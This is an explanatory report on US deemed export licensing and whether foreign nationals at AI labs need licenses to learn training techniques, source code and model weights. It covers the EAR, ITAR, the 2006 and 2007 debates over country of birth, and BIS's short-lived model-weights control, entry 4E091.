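# Deemed Export Licensing and Foreign Nationals' Access to AI Know-How

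## Export controls, personnel vetting and the kinds of AI know-how

A Chinese citizen on a US work visa joins an AI lab in San Francisco. In her first week, a colleague opens an internal document and explains the unpublished recipe for the lab's next model: which data the team uses for training and in what proportions, when it changes the settings during the run, and what it tried and dropped. She doesn't copy any of this or send anything abroad.

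US export law can still treat that conversation as an export to China. When someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the rules treat the release as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The lab must first get a government license if it would need one to send the same material to that country. Whether it needs a license therefore depends largely on the system of lists that defines which technology is "controlled".

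### How export controls work

Export controls are legal limits on the goods, software and information that people and companies may send to other countries or pass to foreigners. Three US departments run these controls, which *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) sorts by purpose: the Treasury enforces sanctions, the State Department licenses weapons, and the Commerce Department handles "dual-use" items, meaning commercial products that also have military or similar uses. The Commerce Department is responsible for controls on commercial AI.

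Within the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export control rules, issues licenses and pursues violators. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), the Reagan administration took these jobs away from the department's trade-promotion arm in 1985 so that the same office would no longer both license and promote exports.

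BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Congress had let the previous statute lapse, and presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in force for nearly all of the period from 1994 to 2018. The 2018 act has no expiry date, and it requires the president to set up a process for placing new controls on "emerging and foundational technologies". Cremean writes that the government identified AI as one of these technologies but was slow to add it to the control list and concentrated on hardware. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and required a license for two Anthropic models, but it withdrew the requirement 18 days later.

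The EAR cover far more items than they restrict. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, every item in the United States is "subject to the EAR", apart from exclusions such as published information and items that another agency controls. This means only that BIS has authority over the item. Whether a license is needed usually depends on what the item is and where it is going.

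The first half of that test uses the Commerce Control List, a catalog of numbered entries. In entry 3E001, the 3 stands for electronics and the E for technology; in other entries, the letters A to D stand for equipment, production and test gear, materials, and software. The last three digits fall in the range that BIS reserves for national security controls. Each entry also lists its reasons for control, such as national security, nuclear nonproliferation or anti-terrorism, and ties each reason to a column in the Commerce Country Chart, which has a row for every country. An X where the row and column meet means that the exporter needs a license, unless an exception applies.

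BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* gives a hypothetical example in which an exporter wants to send a $10,000 item to Chad. The item's entry lists national security and anti-terrorism controls. Chad's row in the Country Chart has an X in the relevant national security column but not in the anti-terrorism column. One X is enough to require a license unless an exception applies. The exception for low-value shipments does not apply, because its limit for this entry is $5,000. The exporter would have to read the terms of other exceptions to see whether one applies.

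If an engineer from Chad looks at a technical drawing at a meeting in Ohio, and the drawing has the same reasons for control as the item, the chart gives the same answer as it does for the shipment. The deemed export idea adds to the ordinary system only by treating the engineer's look at the drawing as an export to Chad.

The chart isn't used for every item. A few entries, including those for eavesdropping devices, require a license for every destination. Items that match no entry are labeled EAR99 and usually need no license, though a military end use or a suspect buyer can still make one necessary.

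Under the law, "technology" means only information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, or to do a few related things such as repair it. The definition, which the Pentagon's export control office (DTSA) reprints in *Technology Definitions*, covers spoken communication as well as drawings and documents. An individual is a "foreign person" unless they are a US citizen, a permanent resident (green card holder) or a protected person such as a refugee. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) make clear that a lab therefore needs no deemed export license to share controlled technology with a Chinese citizen who has a green card.

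### Four kinds of AI know-how

The recipe is one of several things worth stealing from the San Francisco lab, and they can get out in different ways.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A thief with the weights of the model behind ChatGPT and enough suitable chips could run a private copy without doing any of the research. Weights are stored and transferred as a file, usually a very large one, which a lab can keep on a small number of guarded servers.

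Source code is the text that programmers write, as opposed to the object code that a machine runs. At a lab it includes the training pipeline, the software that feeds data to the chips and adjusts the weights. A custom-built pipeline can take tens of thousands of lines, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND. Code sits in a repository, a shared store that many engineers can open, and copies end up on their laptops. A newer risk is that an AI coding assistant with broad access to a lab's code may show employees parts they have no permission to see.

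Training techniques are unpublished methods for building a model, such as a data mixture, a training recipe or a change to the architecture. People in the field often call them algorithmic secrets. RAND uses the term "algorithmic insights", which also covers ways of running a finished model more efficiently or getting better answers out of it. One of RAND's examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to steer its behavior. Someone who obtained that method before it was published could have used it to improve every language model they trained afterwards, though the method alone would not have given them a model to run.

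A technique can be very small. Experts told the RAND team that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Techniques typically leak through a conversation or a glance at someone's screen, which makes them hard to guard. They are also valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023 in which the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell by half about every eight months. At that rate, the same chips become nearly three times as effective in a year.

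The value of a stolen technique depends on whether the thief has the chips, data and capable engineers to use it. The RAND study cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models came close to leading American ones on several benchmarks with reportedly far less computing, thanks in part to better methods. But DeepSeek's famous cost figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, not the research before it, and outside analysts have put the company's hardware spending at well over $500 million. The case still suggests that good methods can make up for some missing hardware, which is why a government might care who learns them.

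The last kind of know-how is practical skill that nobody has written down. An engineer may be able to tell from the shape of a curve that a training run is about to fail, or sense which of ten promising ideas will stop working in a larger model. Law in Action's *Can AI Do That?* excerpts a newspaper article about Meta's attempts to recruit star researchers, in which one insider calls this skill "tribal knowledge" that is almost impossible to replicate. One remark is weak evidence, and highly paid researchers would find the idea flattering. But anyone who has tried to repeat a laboratory procedure from written instructions alone will recognize it.

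AI researchers take this kind of skill with them when they change jobs, which they do often. In January, Fortune (2026) described researchers leaving Thinking Machines, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, to return to OpenAI. The suggested reasons included very large pay packages and better access to computing. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) pointed out that this turnover also hurts labs, because research programs depend on trust and institutional knowledge.

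These kinds of know-how overlap. A single training recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and as something its developers know, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a spy can copy the code, steal the document or get a developer talking. Locking the repository does not stop developers from revealing the recipe in conversation. Even weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

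### Vetting and security clearances

At a workshop in May 2025, twenty specialists consulted by RAND rated how feasible various attacks would be for adversaries of different strength. They were more worried about people than about computers, and gave top priority to human intelligence, which ranges from bribery and blackmail to drawing out an employee who talks too freely. They thought that even an amateur with a few days and $1,000 could plausibly get secrets through a former employee. The ratings are the specialists' judgments and are not based on a count of actual thefts. Still, they fit what is known about AI techniques, since the obvious way to steal a secret that can be explained in three sentences is through someone who knows it.

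Personnel vetting is the usual response. It means investigating whether a person can be trusted with sensitive access, either once before access begins or continuously while it lasts. Investigators may look at the person's work history, criminal record, debts and foreign ties. Employers can do some of this themselves. The RAND study sets out five levels of protection and includes "government-standard personnel vetting" only at the top two, which are meant to protect against the intelligence services of capable states. It adds that labs may need the government's help to implement some measures at those levels.

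The government does its own vetting through security clearances. A clearance is an official decision, after an investigation, that a person is eligible to see classified information. Under Executive Order 12968, normally only US citizens can have one (ClearanceJobs, *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens*). Naturalized citizens have the same eligibility as other citizens (ClearanceJobs, 2020). Permanent residents do not qualify.

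As a narrow exception, a non-citizen may receive a Limited Access Authorization. It goes no higher than the Secret level, according to *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, guidance from DCSA, the Pentagon agency that handles clearances. The authorization covers a single program or project and ends when the work does. The government grants it rarely, to people with an unusual skill or urgently needed expertise, and generally must show that no one with a clearance is available.

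A lab's training techniques are currently, in the ordinary case, unclassified trade secrets, so an employee needs no security clearance to read about them.

Licensing and vetting also sort people differently. Three colleagues at a lab might read the same document: a Chinese citizen on a work visa, a Chinese citizen with a green card, and an American with heavy debts and a grudge against the company. If the recipe in it were controlled for China, the lab would need a license only for the visa holder. Competent vetters would examine all three and would probably worry most about the American. Neither Chinese citizen could get a security clearance, however trustworthy, while the American would be eligible in principle but might be denied because of the debts.

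On that comparison, licensing looks like a poor substitute, but it has one large practical advantage: it already exists. The statute is permanent, BIS has an application process, and each deemed export application concerns one named person, whose background BIS considers before deciding. A government that wanted some check on who learns a lab's methods could extend this system to training techniques without creating a clearance system for private companies.

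Requiring licenses for foreign nationals' access to AI know-how could do a lot of harm, because so many people in the field are foreign nationals. Brookings' *The tension between AI export control and U.S. AI innovation* (2024) cites a 2021 report from the National Foundation for American Policy, in which foreign nationals made up 72 percent of full-time graduate students in computer and information sciences at US universities and 74 percent in electrical engineering. The commentary argues that if the government controlled much of advanced AI technology, American universities could no longer do AI research effectively. That warning doesn't apply directly to frontier labs, because universities, unlike those labs, publish most of what they find, and published work is outside the EAR. But the labs hire from the same graduate programs. Could a license requirement on access to training techniques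 serve as a way to vet the people who hold them, and how much harm would it do?

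## When sharing knowledge inside the United States counts as an export

A license requirement can screen only the people it applies to, and the deemed export rule leaves out many of the foreign-born staff at an AI lab. Before anyone explained the training recipe to the new hire in San Francisco, a careful lab would have worked through six questions:

1. Is the material technology or source code?
2. Would the conversation release it?
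3. Is the recipient a foreign person?
4. Which country does the export count as going to?
5. Does sending this material to that country require a license?
6. Does an exception apply?

The answers to the first four questions come mainly from two short passages of the EAR. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines a deemed export and gives the rule for assigning it to a country, and BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016) defines a release. The answers to the last two come from the control list, the Country Chart and the exceptions, which work much as they do for a shipment.

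### What counts as a release

The deemed export rule in Section 734.13 covers technology and source code "but not object code". A foreign employee can therefore run a compiled program without triggering the rule, but looking at its source code might trigger it. The distinction makes some sense, because reading source code shows how a program works, not just what it does. Sending source code or object code out of the country is still an ordinary export.

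Under section 734.15, technology or source code is released when a foreign person either learns it by inspecting an item or receives it from someone in speech or writing. An inspection counts only if it reveals the technology or source code. A visitor who walks past a row of servers probably learns nothing about how to train a model, but she may receive an export if she reads the whiteboard next to them.

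Handing over a password can also require a license. The section covers any act that causes a release through "access information", such as a decryption key, and requires the same authorization as exporting the material itself. If an administrator gives a foreign colleague the key to a repository of controlled code and she uses it to read the code, he has caused a release even if he never showed her the code himself.

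An older BIS guide, *"Deemed Export" Questions and Answers*, also counted technology made available "by practice or application" under the guidance of someone who knew it. That phrase seems to describe how engineers pick up unwritten skills. The present definition omits it, but this may not matter much in practice, since an experienced engineer who teaches a newcomer will nearly always talk while doing it.

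BIS says it has the rule because of everyday contact of this kind. In its *Deemed Export FAQs*, which predate 2013, the agency argues that nothing discloses design know-how more effectively than working side by side in a laboratory or on a factory floor.

### Which country the export goes to

The rule covers every foreign person in the country, including employees, students, tourists, sailors and diplomats. It doesn't regulate hiring, so a lab may employ anyone with the right to work in the United States and needs a license only for what it then shows them.

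Once the recipient counts as a foreign person, section 734.13 assigns the export to that person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". The BIS FAQs give the example of an Indian citizen with permanent residency in the United Kingdom. A company that shares technology with him in Britain is exporting to Britain, and this remains true if he visits a plant in Germany or comes to the United States, as long as he keeps his British residency. If he becomes a British citizen while remaining an Indian one, his British citizenship counts because it is more recent.

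When a person's status is unclear, for instance because there are signs of involvement with a foreign missile program, an employer can ask BIS to decide where the person's "stronger ties" lie. BIS will then look at family, professional, financial and employment connections. This is close to an investigation of the individual, but under the FAQs BIS does it to settle an uncertain status, not routinely for everyone with two passports.

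A visitor's employer can matter more than his nationality. The FAQs compare two Indians with links to an organization on the Entity List, a list of foreign organizations that face special license requirements. One used to work there, and an American company may hire him and show him anything it could send to India without a license. The other is on sabbatical but still employed there, so BIS treats sharing technology with him as a transfer to his employer. The company needs a license even to discuss proprietary technology with him that is not controlled for India. An AI lab that hosted a visiting researcher from a listed Chinese university would presumably face the same requirement.

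Even when the chart calls for a license, an exception may remove the need for one. Some exceptions depend on who employs the person. The older BIS guide describes a January 2000 change that let US companies share some encryption technology with their own foreign employees without a license. The exception did not cover an employee of a Romanian firm who was working at an American company.

### The stricter rule for weapons

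The State Department uses a different test under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), its rules on weapons and related technical data. The text that CustomsMobile checked in May 2025 treats a release to a foreign person as an export to every country where that person "has held or holds citizenship or holds permanent residency". This includes countries where the person gave up citizenship decades ago, but not those where they were only once a permanent resident.

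The two agencies rewrote their definitions together in 2016 and chose to keep this difference. In *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), BIS wrote that the two sets of rules should use common terms where possible and make the differences clear where their concerns differed. *Get Ready Here They Come*, a note from the law firm Wiley, points out that BIS's revision wrote a long-standing policy into the regulation.

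According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Regulations to Be Amended*, the State Department proposed changing its test to count only the citizenships and permanent residencies a person currently holds. It had concluded from experience that someone's former citizenship or permanent residency in a country shouldn't automatically make a release to them an export to that country.

Neither rule covers sharing knowledge with green card holders. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, written for the university's researchers, lists them as US persons who may receive technical data and technology that the law keeps from foreign persons.

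### Five colleagues in one meeting

Suppose five people at the lab attend a meeting where someone explains the recipe. Suppose also that the government has put the recipe on the control list, that exporting it requires a license for China and India but not for Canada or the United Kingdom, and that no exception applies. None of the five has a link to a listed organization. The Canadian was a Chinese citizen until she naturalized, and neither she nor the Indian has a green card. The table's last column shows the result if the information were weapons data under ITAR.

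| Colleague | Foreign person? | Country under the EAR | License needed? | Countries under ITAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a US work visa | Yes | China | Yes | China |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | No | None | No | None |
| Chinese-born Canadian citizen | Yes | Canada | No | Canada and China |
| Indian citizen with UK permanent residency | Yes | United Kingdom | No | India and United Kingdom |
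| US citizen | No | None | No | None |

Three of the five have a personal connection to China, and the lab needs a license for one of them, the visa holder. The lab could lawfully hold the meeting tomorrow if it asked that person to leave the room.

Whether a lab needs a license can change even when the people and the recipe stay the same. When the visa holder gets her green card, the lab no longer needs a license for her. If the Indian colleague loses his British residency, releases to him would presumably count as exports to India, and the lab would need a license it didn't need before. An employer who looked only at his passport would have wrongly treated him as Indian from the start. To apply the rule correctly, a lab has to know each foreign employee's citizenships and permanent residencies, and the order in which they acquired them.

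### Offices abroad

Several frontier labs also have research staff outside the United States. Releasing controlled technology or source code abroad to a foreign person from another country is a deemed reexport. Under section 734.14, BIS likewise treats the release as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

Suppose the lab sends the recipe to its London office. This is an ordinary export to the United Kingdom and, on the assumptions above, needs no license. A British engineer there then explains the recipe to an Indian colleague on a UK work visa. The explanation is a deemed reexport to India and needs a license, even though nobody in the conversation is American and the recipe never leaves the building. It would not need a license if the Indian colleague were a permanent resident of the United Kingdom.

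Under the older BIS guide, the American company is responsible for the license if it shares the technology with the foreign employee directly, and the overseas firm is responsible if it passes the technology on. For a lab, a video call from San Francisco and a conversation in the London office can therefore create duties for different parts of the company.

BIS's *§ 734.20 Activities that are not deemed reexports* spares overseas offices some of this work. Under one provision, an office that may lawfully receive the technology can share it with an employee if it knows that the EAR would also allow the export to the employee's most recent country. The London office could use this provision to brief a Canadian. According to BIS's *Deemed Reexport Guidance*, the agency first issued these terms as guidance in October 2013 and added them to the regulations in 2016.

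American rules can also apply to work done abroad. The older guide gives the example of a Canadian subsidiary that develops controlled chip-making technology and shares it with a Chinese employee. Sharing it may require a US license if the subsidiary drew on controlled American technology or mixed it into its own, depending on the proportion. A lab whose offices all work in one codebase would find it hard to separate the British share from the American one. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Re-Exports* lists remote access among the ways a deemed reexport may arise, so a lab would have to check who can open a controlled repository from overseas, as well as which files it has sent there.

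### From intent to nationality

The rule has depended on nationality only since 1994. Before then, a release inside the United States was an export if it took place "with the knowledge or intent" that the data would go to a foreign country, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology* (2004). An engineer who explained a design to a foreign colleague had exported it only if he knew or intended that it would leave the country.

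In 1994 BIS's predecessor agency replaced this with the current approach, under which any release to a foreign national was "deemed to be an export" to the person's home country, regardless of what anyone knew or intended. A former BIS lawyer told the inspectors that industry had asked for clearer language, but BIS had very little information about the reasons for the change.

Companies might prefer the newer version because an employer can check someone's immigration status, but can only guess whether they will go home in five years and what they will take with them. The drawback is that the rule covers people who have no intention of leaving and, as the green card case shows, exempts some who might leave.

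The inspectors were uneasy about the exemption for permanent residents. It seemed to assume that these residents had committed to the United States and would probably stay. But a green card holder never has to become a citizen, and can travel back and forth to her home country with controlled technology without government monitoring. The inspector general had raised the matter in 1999 and 2000 without result, and now urged BIS to take it up with Congress or the National Security Council.

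BIS did not always treat deemed exports like other exports. U.S. policy was to deny licenses for nearly all exports to Iran and Iraq, yet between October 1999 and June 2003 the agency approved 78 of 107 deemed export applications for nationals of the two countries. It relied on a 1997 legal opinion, which held that a statute against exports to Iran did not cover sharing information with a person outside Iran unless the speaker knew that the listener meant to take or send it there. The inspectors objected that this restored the test of knowledge and intent that the 1994 wording had removed. They had a point about the wording, but the opinion left some room for judgment about individuals, which a blanket refusal would not have.

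### The argument over country of birth

The inspector general's most disputed proposal was that BIS require a license whenever a foreign national was born in a country for which the technology was controlled, whatever citizenship or residency the person had acquired since. The report gives the example of a person born in Iran who has become a Canadian citizen. BIS treated her as a Canadian even if she had kept her Iranian citizenship, and most technology could go to Canada without a license. If she had come straight from Iran on a work visa, her employer would have had to apply for a license and the government would have screened her.

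In 1998, the State Department had similarly advised Commerce to consider place of birth, because nationals of states that sponsored terrorism might travel on European passports. When the inspectors asked about this advice six years later, BIS could not tell them whether it had replied.

BIS first told the inspectors that it was willing to consider a change, but noted that people traditionally understood citizenship as a substantial personal connection to a country. It added that it already reviewed a foreign national's personal, professional and financial contacts when it handled an application. The second point did not address the inspectors' complaint, because nobody had to file an application for the Iranian-born Canadian.

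In March 2005, BIS requested comment on the idea in *Revision and Clarification of Deemed Export Related Regulatory Requirements* (2005), an advance notice issued before any formal proposed rule. BIS asked how many foreign nationals would newly need licenses and what compliance would cost. University associations had already written in COGR's *Summary of University Concerns with Commerce IG Report* (2004) that the inspectors' recommendations caused them "grave concern".

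BIS received 311 comments, and almost all of those on country of birth opposed the change. Its notice in the Federal Register (2006) summarizes the objections. Many commenters thought the change would make foreign students and researchers feel unwelcome at a time when their numbers were already falling. Universities and companies wrote that they relied on the government's visa checks to guard against unlawful releases. Companies feared that sorting their employees by birthplace would break privacy and anti-discrimination laws in the United States and abroad. Others argued that the change was unfair because people choose their citizenship but not their birthplace. Many also complained that the inspectors had offered no evidence that the change would improve security.

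The complaint about evidence was serious, because the inspectors' Canadian example was hypothetical. But the gap in coverage they had identified was real, and the example explained it well. Knowing that someone became a Canadian citizen last year does little to help a government determine whether she has ties to Iran.

BIS withdrew the notice on May 31, 2006. It reasoned that people may have ethnic ties to a country without being loyal to its government, and that someone who acquires a new citizenship or permanent residency has shown allegiance to the new country. It preferred this kind of declaration to "the mere geographical circumstances of birth". BIS gave citizenship and permanent residency equal weight, although the argument is stronger for citizenship. People often seek permanent residency for a job or a family, and it usually involves no oath.

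In the same notice, BIS declined to broaden the word "use" in the definition of technology. The regulations defined "use" as a list of six activities, from operation and installation to overhaul "and" refurbishing. The inspectors wanted to change "and" to "or", so that information about any one activity would be enough. They had found fermenters large enough to be controlled for their possible role in biological weapons at two universities, where almost any student or researcher could normally get access to them. BIS kept the "and" because it reasoned that only someone who knew all six activities would know enough to copy or improve the machine. An entry on the control list can, however, name a single activity such as repair. The narrow definition of "use" would not help a lab much with a training recipe, because a recipe is information for developing a model.

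### The committee's alternative

BIS referred the broader question to an outside panel, the Deemed Export Advisory Committee. Its eleven members came from industry, universities and government, and included a former deputy director of the CIA. Norman Augustine, the retired head of Lockheed Martin, chaired it. The committee's December 2007 report, *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization*, rejected the existing system but did not adopt the inspector general's remedy.

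The committee found that BIS's criteria for judging a person's loyalty "appear superficial". It compared two British citizens who were both born in Iran. One grew up there and only recently became British, while the other moved to the United Kingdom and became a citizen shortly after birth. BIS treated both as British, and a rule based only on birthplace would have treated both as Iranian. The committee wanted officials to consider where a person had lived over their lifetime, along with their birthplace, current citizenship, and past and present activities.

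This assessment of "probable loyalty" would have been the first of seven steps. If it revealed a tie to a proscribed country or another serious concern about loyalty, the government would normally refuse the application. For everyone else, the committee wanted far fewer controls, an approach it called building "high walls" around "small fields". The government would refuse access to the small number of technologies with truly significant military uses, and would generally require no license for knowledge readily available abroad. Companies and universities with good compliance records could become "trusted entities" and handle most of the remaining cases themselves.

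The committee was free to suggest something so different because no treaty required the rule. According to the committee, the United States was the only member of the multilateral export control groups that licensed deemed exports. Other countries relied largely on visas, intelligence and the protection of commercial secrets. The committee decided against relying on visas alone, mainly because most visa staff could not judge the security implications of fast-moving science.

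The committee noted that the rule did not apply to green card holders, wherever they had lived before, but did not clearly recommend keeping or ending the exemption. Burns (2007), writing on an export law blog, observed that the report had "finessed" the problem. If past residence was evidence of loyalty, it was hard to see why a green card should make it irrelevant.

Business groups liked the idea of fewer controls but not the loyalty assessment. In February 2008, twelve of them wrote to the commerce secretary, warning that the committee's criteria would amount to processing "Top Secret security clearances for thousands of foreign nationals", according to a summary of the letter by the National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC, 2008). The committee had proposed that outside experts review the control list every year, with the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to add or keep an item. But the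 groups complained that it had offered no criteria for revising the list, and they feared that the list would stay long while more people needed licenses. If that happened, they predicted, applications would rise from between 900 and 1,000 a year to many thousands, and companies would move research abroad.

The committee had tried to prevent delays by treating silence from the government after 30 days as approval, unless officials extended the deadline for a particular case. With so many applications, though, officials would have had to extend many deadlines or let many people pass the loyalty step without review. Assessing each person more fully takes staff and time, which the citizenship rule does not require.

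Before 2016, the regulations referred to a foreign national's "home country or countries", as the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) shows, and BIS applied its preference for the latest status as a matter of policy. The 2016 revision wrote that preference into the regulations, replacing the phrase with the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an Iranian-born Canadian joined an American AI lab today on a work visa, the lab would generally treat her as a Canadian.

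## Which AI know-how the rules control now

The San Francisco lab could ordinarily explain its training recipe to the Chinese visa holder today without a license, because no entry on the control list appears to cover general methods of training AI models. In January 2025 BIS added an entry for model weights, but it never enforced the entry and removed it in November 2026.

The list does cover some other things a lab may have, most clearly technology for advanced chips. A lab's models may also produce controlled information about weapons or pathogens in response to an employee's question.

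### What makes technology controlled

The recipe meets the EAR's definition of technology because the lab needs it to develop an item, in this case its next model. Under BIS's rules on scope, information that does not meet this definition, such as the lab's advertising plans, is not subject to the EAR.

Meeting the definition doesn't by itself create a license requirement. According to a note to the definition, which DTSA reprints, the control list and its General Technology Note determine which technology BIS controls. The General Technology Note limits most technology entries to what is "required" for a listed item. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* limits "required" to the portion of the technology "peculiarly responsible" for reaching or exceeding the performance, characteristics or functions that the entry controls.

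Entry 3A090 includes chips with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more, according to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). This figure measures how much calculation a chip can do. If a company designs a chip that scores 5,000, the circuit arrangement that takes it past 4,800 is required technology. The specification for the trays that carry finished chips around the factory is not required technology, even if production would stop without the trays. The circuit arrangement remains required technology even if the company also uses it in a chip that scores below 4,800.

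The entries for chip technology don't cover training recipes, because a recipe depends on fast chips but isn't what makes them fast. BIS would have to write a new control to cover them.

### Why published work falls outside

Under section 734.7 of the EAR, unclassified technology or software is "published", and no longer subject to the regulations, once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. A lab can meet this test by posting a technique on a public website, publishing it in a freely available journal, placing it in a public library, or presenting it at a conference open to anyone interested.

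The exclusion can apply before publication. A researcher may send a manuscript, algorithm or computer-readable dataset to a foreign co-author, a journal editor or the organizers of an open conference, provided she intends the contents to become public if the submission is accepted. A few kinds of material remain controlled after publication, including some encryption software and files that a machine can use to make gun parts.

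Oddly, if BIS did put the recipe on the control list for China, the lab would need a license to explain it to one Chinese colleague in a closed meeting, but apparently not to post it publicly, where anyone in China could read it. The usual defense of the exclusion is that controlling widely available information would be futile and would hinder research. That defense works well for information that is already public, but less well for a secret that its owner is about to release. However, a lab that guards a recipe from its competitors has little reason to publish it.

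Section 734.8 excludes from the rules unpublished technology and software that arise from "fundamental research" and that the researchers intend to publish. BIS defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A university group can therefore discuss unfinished results with a Chinese doctoral student while working toward a conference paper.

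The exclusion covers the results of the research but not the controlled technology used to produce them. If a company lends the group a controlled chip design for its experiments, the group may still need a license to show the design to the student.

Company research can also count as fundamental research, but only if the researchers are free to publish. BIS allows a sponsor to check that a paper doesn't reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied, and it allows anyone to delay a paper briefly to protect a patent. If managers review papers to decide whether competitors should see the results at all, the research does not qualify, because the researchers can't publish without permission.

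A technique can become subject to the EAR and later stop being covered. For example, a researcher at an AI lab might discover in March that a new data mixture cuts the cost of training by a third, and in April the managers might decide to keep it secret. Under a note to section 734.8, technology that a company decides to keep proprietary becomes subject to the EAR, so the mixture is covered from April at the latest. It stops being covered when the lab describes it in an open paper two years later. If the paper gives the general idea but withholds the proportions, the proportions remain covered.

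### What the lab has, item by item

A secret technique that no entry on the Commerce Control List describes is classified as EAR99, so the lab can share it with nearly all of its staff without a license. An exception is a visitor who still works for an organization on the Entity List. She could read the lab's published papers, but the lab would probably need a license to show her an unpublished technique.

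**Chips and computers.** Entry 3E001 covers technology for the advanced chips in 3A090, and 4E001 covers technology for computers that contain them. A lab that designs its own chips, or works closely with a company that does, probably has some of this technology. Knowing how to run a large cluster of purchased chips is less likely to count, because technology for the "use" of a machine must cover all six activities in BIS's definition, including refurbishing, which a lab's engineers may never do. BIS's special rule for foreign-made goods that will go into supercomputers applies to machines in or bound for China or Macau, so it would not apply to a cluster in Texas.

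Training source code and other code that merely runs on controlled computers don't seem to fall under any control entry, although a large codebase may include encryption components that do. Software for designing or making controlled computers has its own entries. Code that the lab has released as open source is generally outside the rules.

No entry appears to name training techniques such as data mixtures, training schedules or changes to a model's architecture. A technique could still fall under an entry for something else. For example, if a defense contractor developed a training method specifically to make a controlled guidance system work, the method might be required technology for that system. A method for improving general-purpose language models overall is much harder to tie to a listed item.

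The table shows how the rules apply to unpublished material as of December 2026. It covers a recipient who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa and has no tie to a listed organization.

| What the lab shares | Is there an entry for it? | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chip technology | Yes | Sometimes, depending on the entry |
| Training source code | Apparently not | Usually no |
| Model weights | Not since November 19, 2026 | Usually no |
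| Training techniques | Apparently not | Usually no |
| A model's answer | Depends on what the answer contains | Yes, if BIS controls that information for China |

The government can require a license without relying on the Commerce Control List. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required one for two Anthropic models, even though BIS was not enforcing the entry for model weights that was still in the regulations.

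### The short history of entry 4E091

BIS has written only one entry for model weights, 4E091, which it published in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule was mainly about chips. It would have required a license to send the most advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies and limits on how much computing power most other countries could buy. 4E091 set similar controls for weights.

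The control covered the weights and other learned values of a model trained with at least 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion operations a second nonstop, would take almost four months to reach that total. The count included operations used for later fine-tuning but not those used to collect and prepare the data.

BIS based its threshold on the amount of computation used in training because this is a reasonable stand-in for a model's capability, and developers budget for it before training. It promised to consider better measures as they became available. It saw no point in a lower threshold, since models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations were already stored around the world and foreign developers could supply their own.

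The threshold could also rise as published models improved. The entry excluded published weights, as well as closed models trained with less computation than it would take to match the best published model. If the best published model had become as capable as a typical model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, every closed model trained with less would have become exempt. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free to download. Developers could also fine-tune a published model, up to a limit, without bringing the result under the entry.

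Exporting the weights of the remaining models required a license for every destination. BIS would normally refuse a license unless the recipient was based in the United States or one of 18 partner destinations, such as Japan and the United Kingdom. A license exception covered many transfers to companies from those places. BIS explained that even one leak could be disastrous, because anyone with the weights could copy them endlessly and would find it easier to remove the model's safeguards.

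#### How the entry treated foreign staff

BIS classified model weights as technology, as the E in 4E091 indicates. If it had treated them like object code, a lab could have shared them with anyone inside the United States without making a deemed export. Because the deemed export rule did cover weights, BIS had to decide what to do about the thousands of foreign nationals who work for AI companies.

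The AI Diffusion Rule exempted most foreign employees from its license requirement for deemed exports, whatever their nationality. In the rule's introduction, BIS wrote that the requirement would not apply to deemed exports to people employed by companies based in the United States or a partner destination. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of most of the text, shows that the exemption in the regulation itself was narrower and covered only "permanent regular employees" as an existing section of the EAR defines them. That meant people whose jobs would last at least a year, and long-term contractors who worked full time and exclusively for the company, under its direction, and had signed a nondisclosure certification.

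A Chinese citizen on the lab's permanent staff could therefore have worked with the weights freely, but not one who was a three-month intern, a visiting professor whose university still employed her, or a consultant who split his week between two companies.

The law firm ArentFox Schiff summarized the exemption in *The Parting Blow* as meaning that releases to permanent regular employees needed no license. That was true of the worldwide license requirement, the only one the exemption mentioned. But the entry also had a separate anti-terrorism control for Iran, Syria and North Korea, so under the wording of the rule, a release to an Iranian citizen on the permanent staff might still have needed a license.

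BIS took the exemption's definition of an employee from the section on foreign companies that share American technology with their own staff. One option in that section requires the company to screen employees for "substantive contacts" with countries under a US arms embargo, such as regular travel, business relationships or a home there. BIS did not attach that condition to the exemption for weights, and was apparently willing to let the labs decide which employees to trust.

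#### Why BIS left out training techniques

BIS considered other parts of a model and chose to control the weights. It argued that an adversary might obtain or reverse engineer the architecture and supporting code but could not use the model without its weights. It also argued that the adversary could not train new weights without thousands of advanced chips, which BIS already controlled.

This argument is good when applied to the theft of a particular model, but weaker for techniques, which help a developer train the next model with fewer chips. An adversary that already has some chips, as China does, would gain from such techniques. BIS acknowledged something close to this elsewhere in the same document, when it said closed models were ahead of open ones partly because "proprietary algorithmic advances" let the developers of closed models get more from the same computing power.

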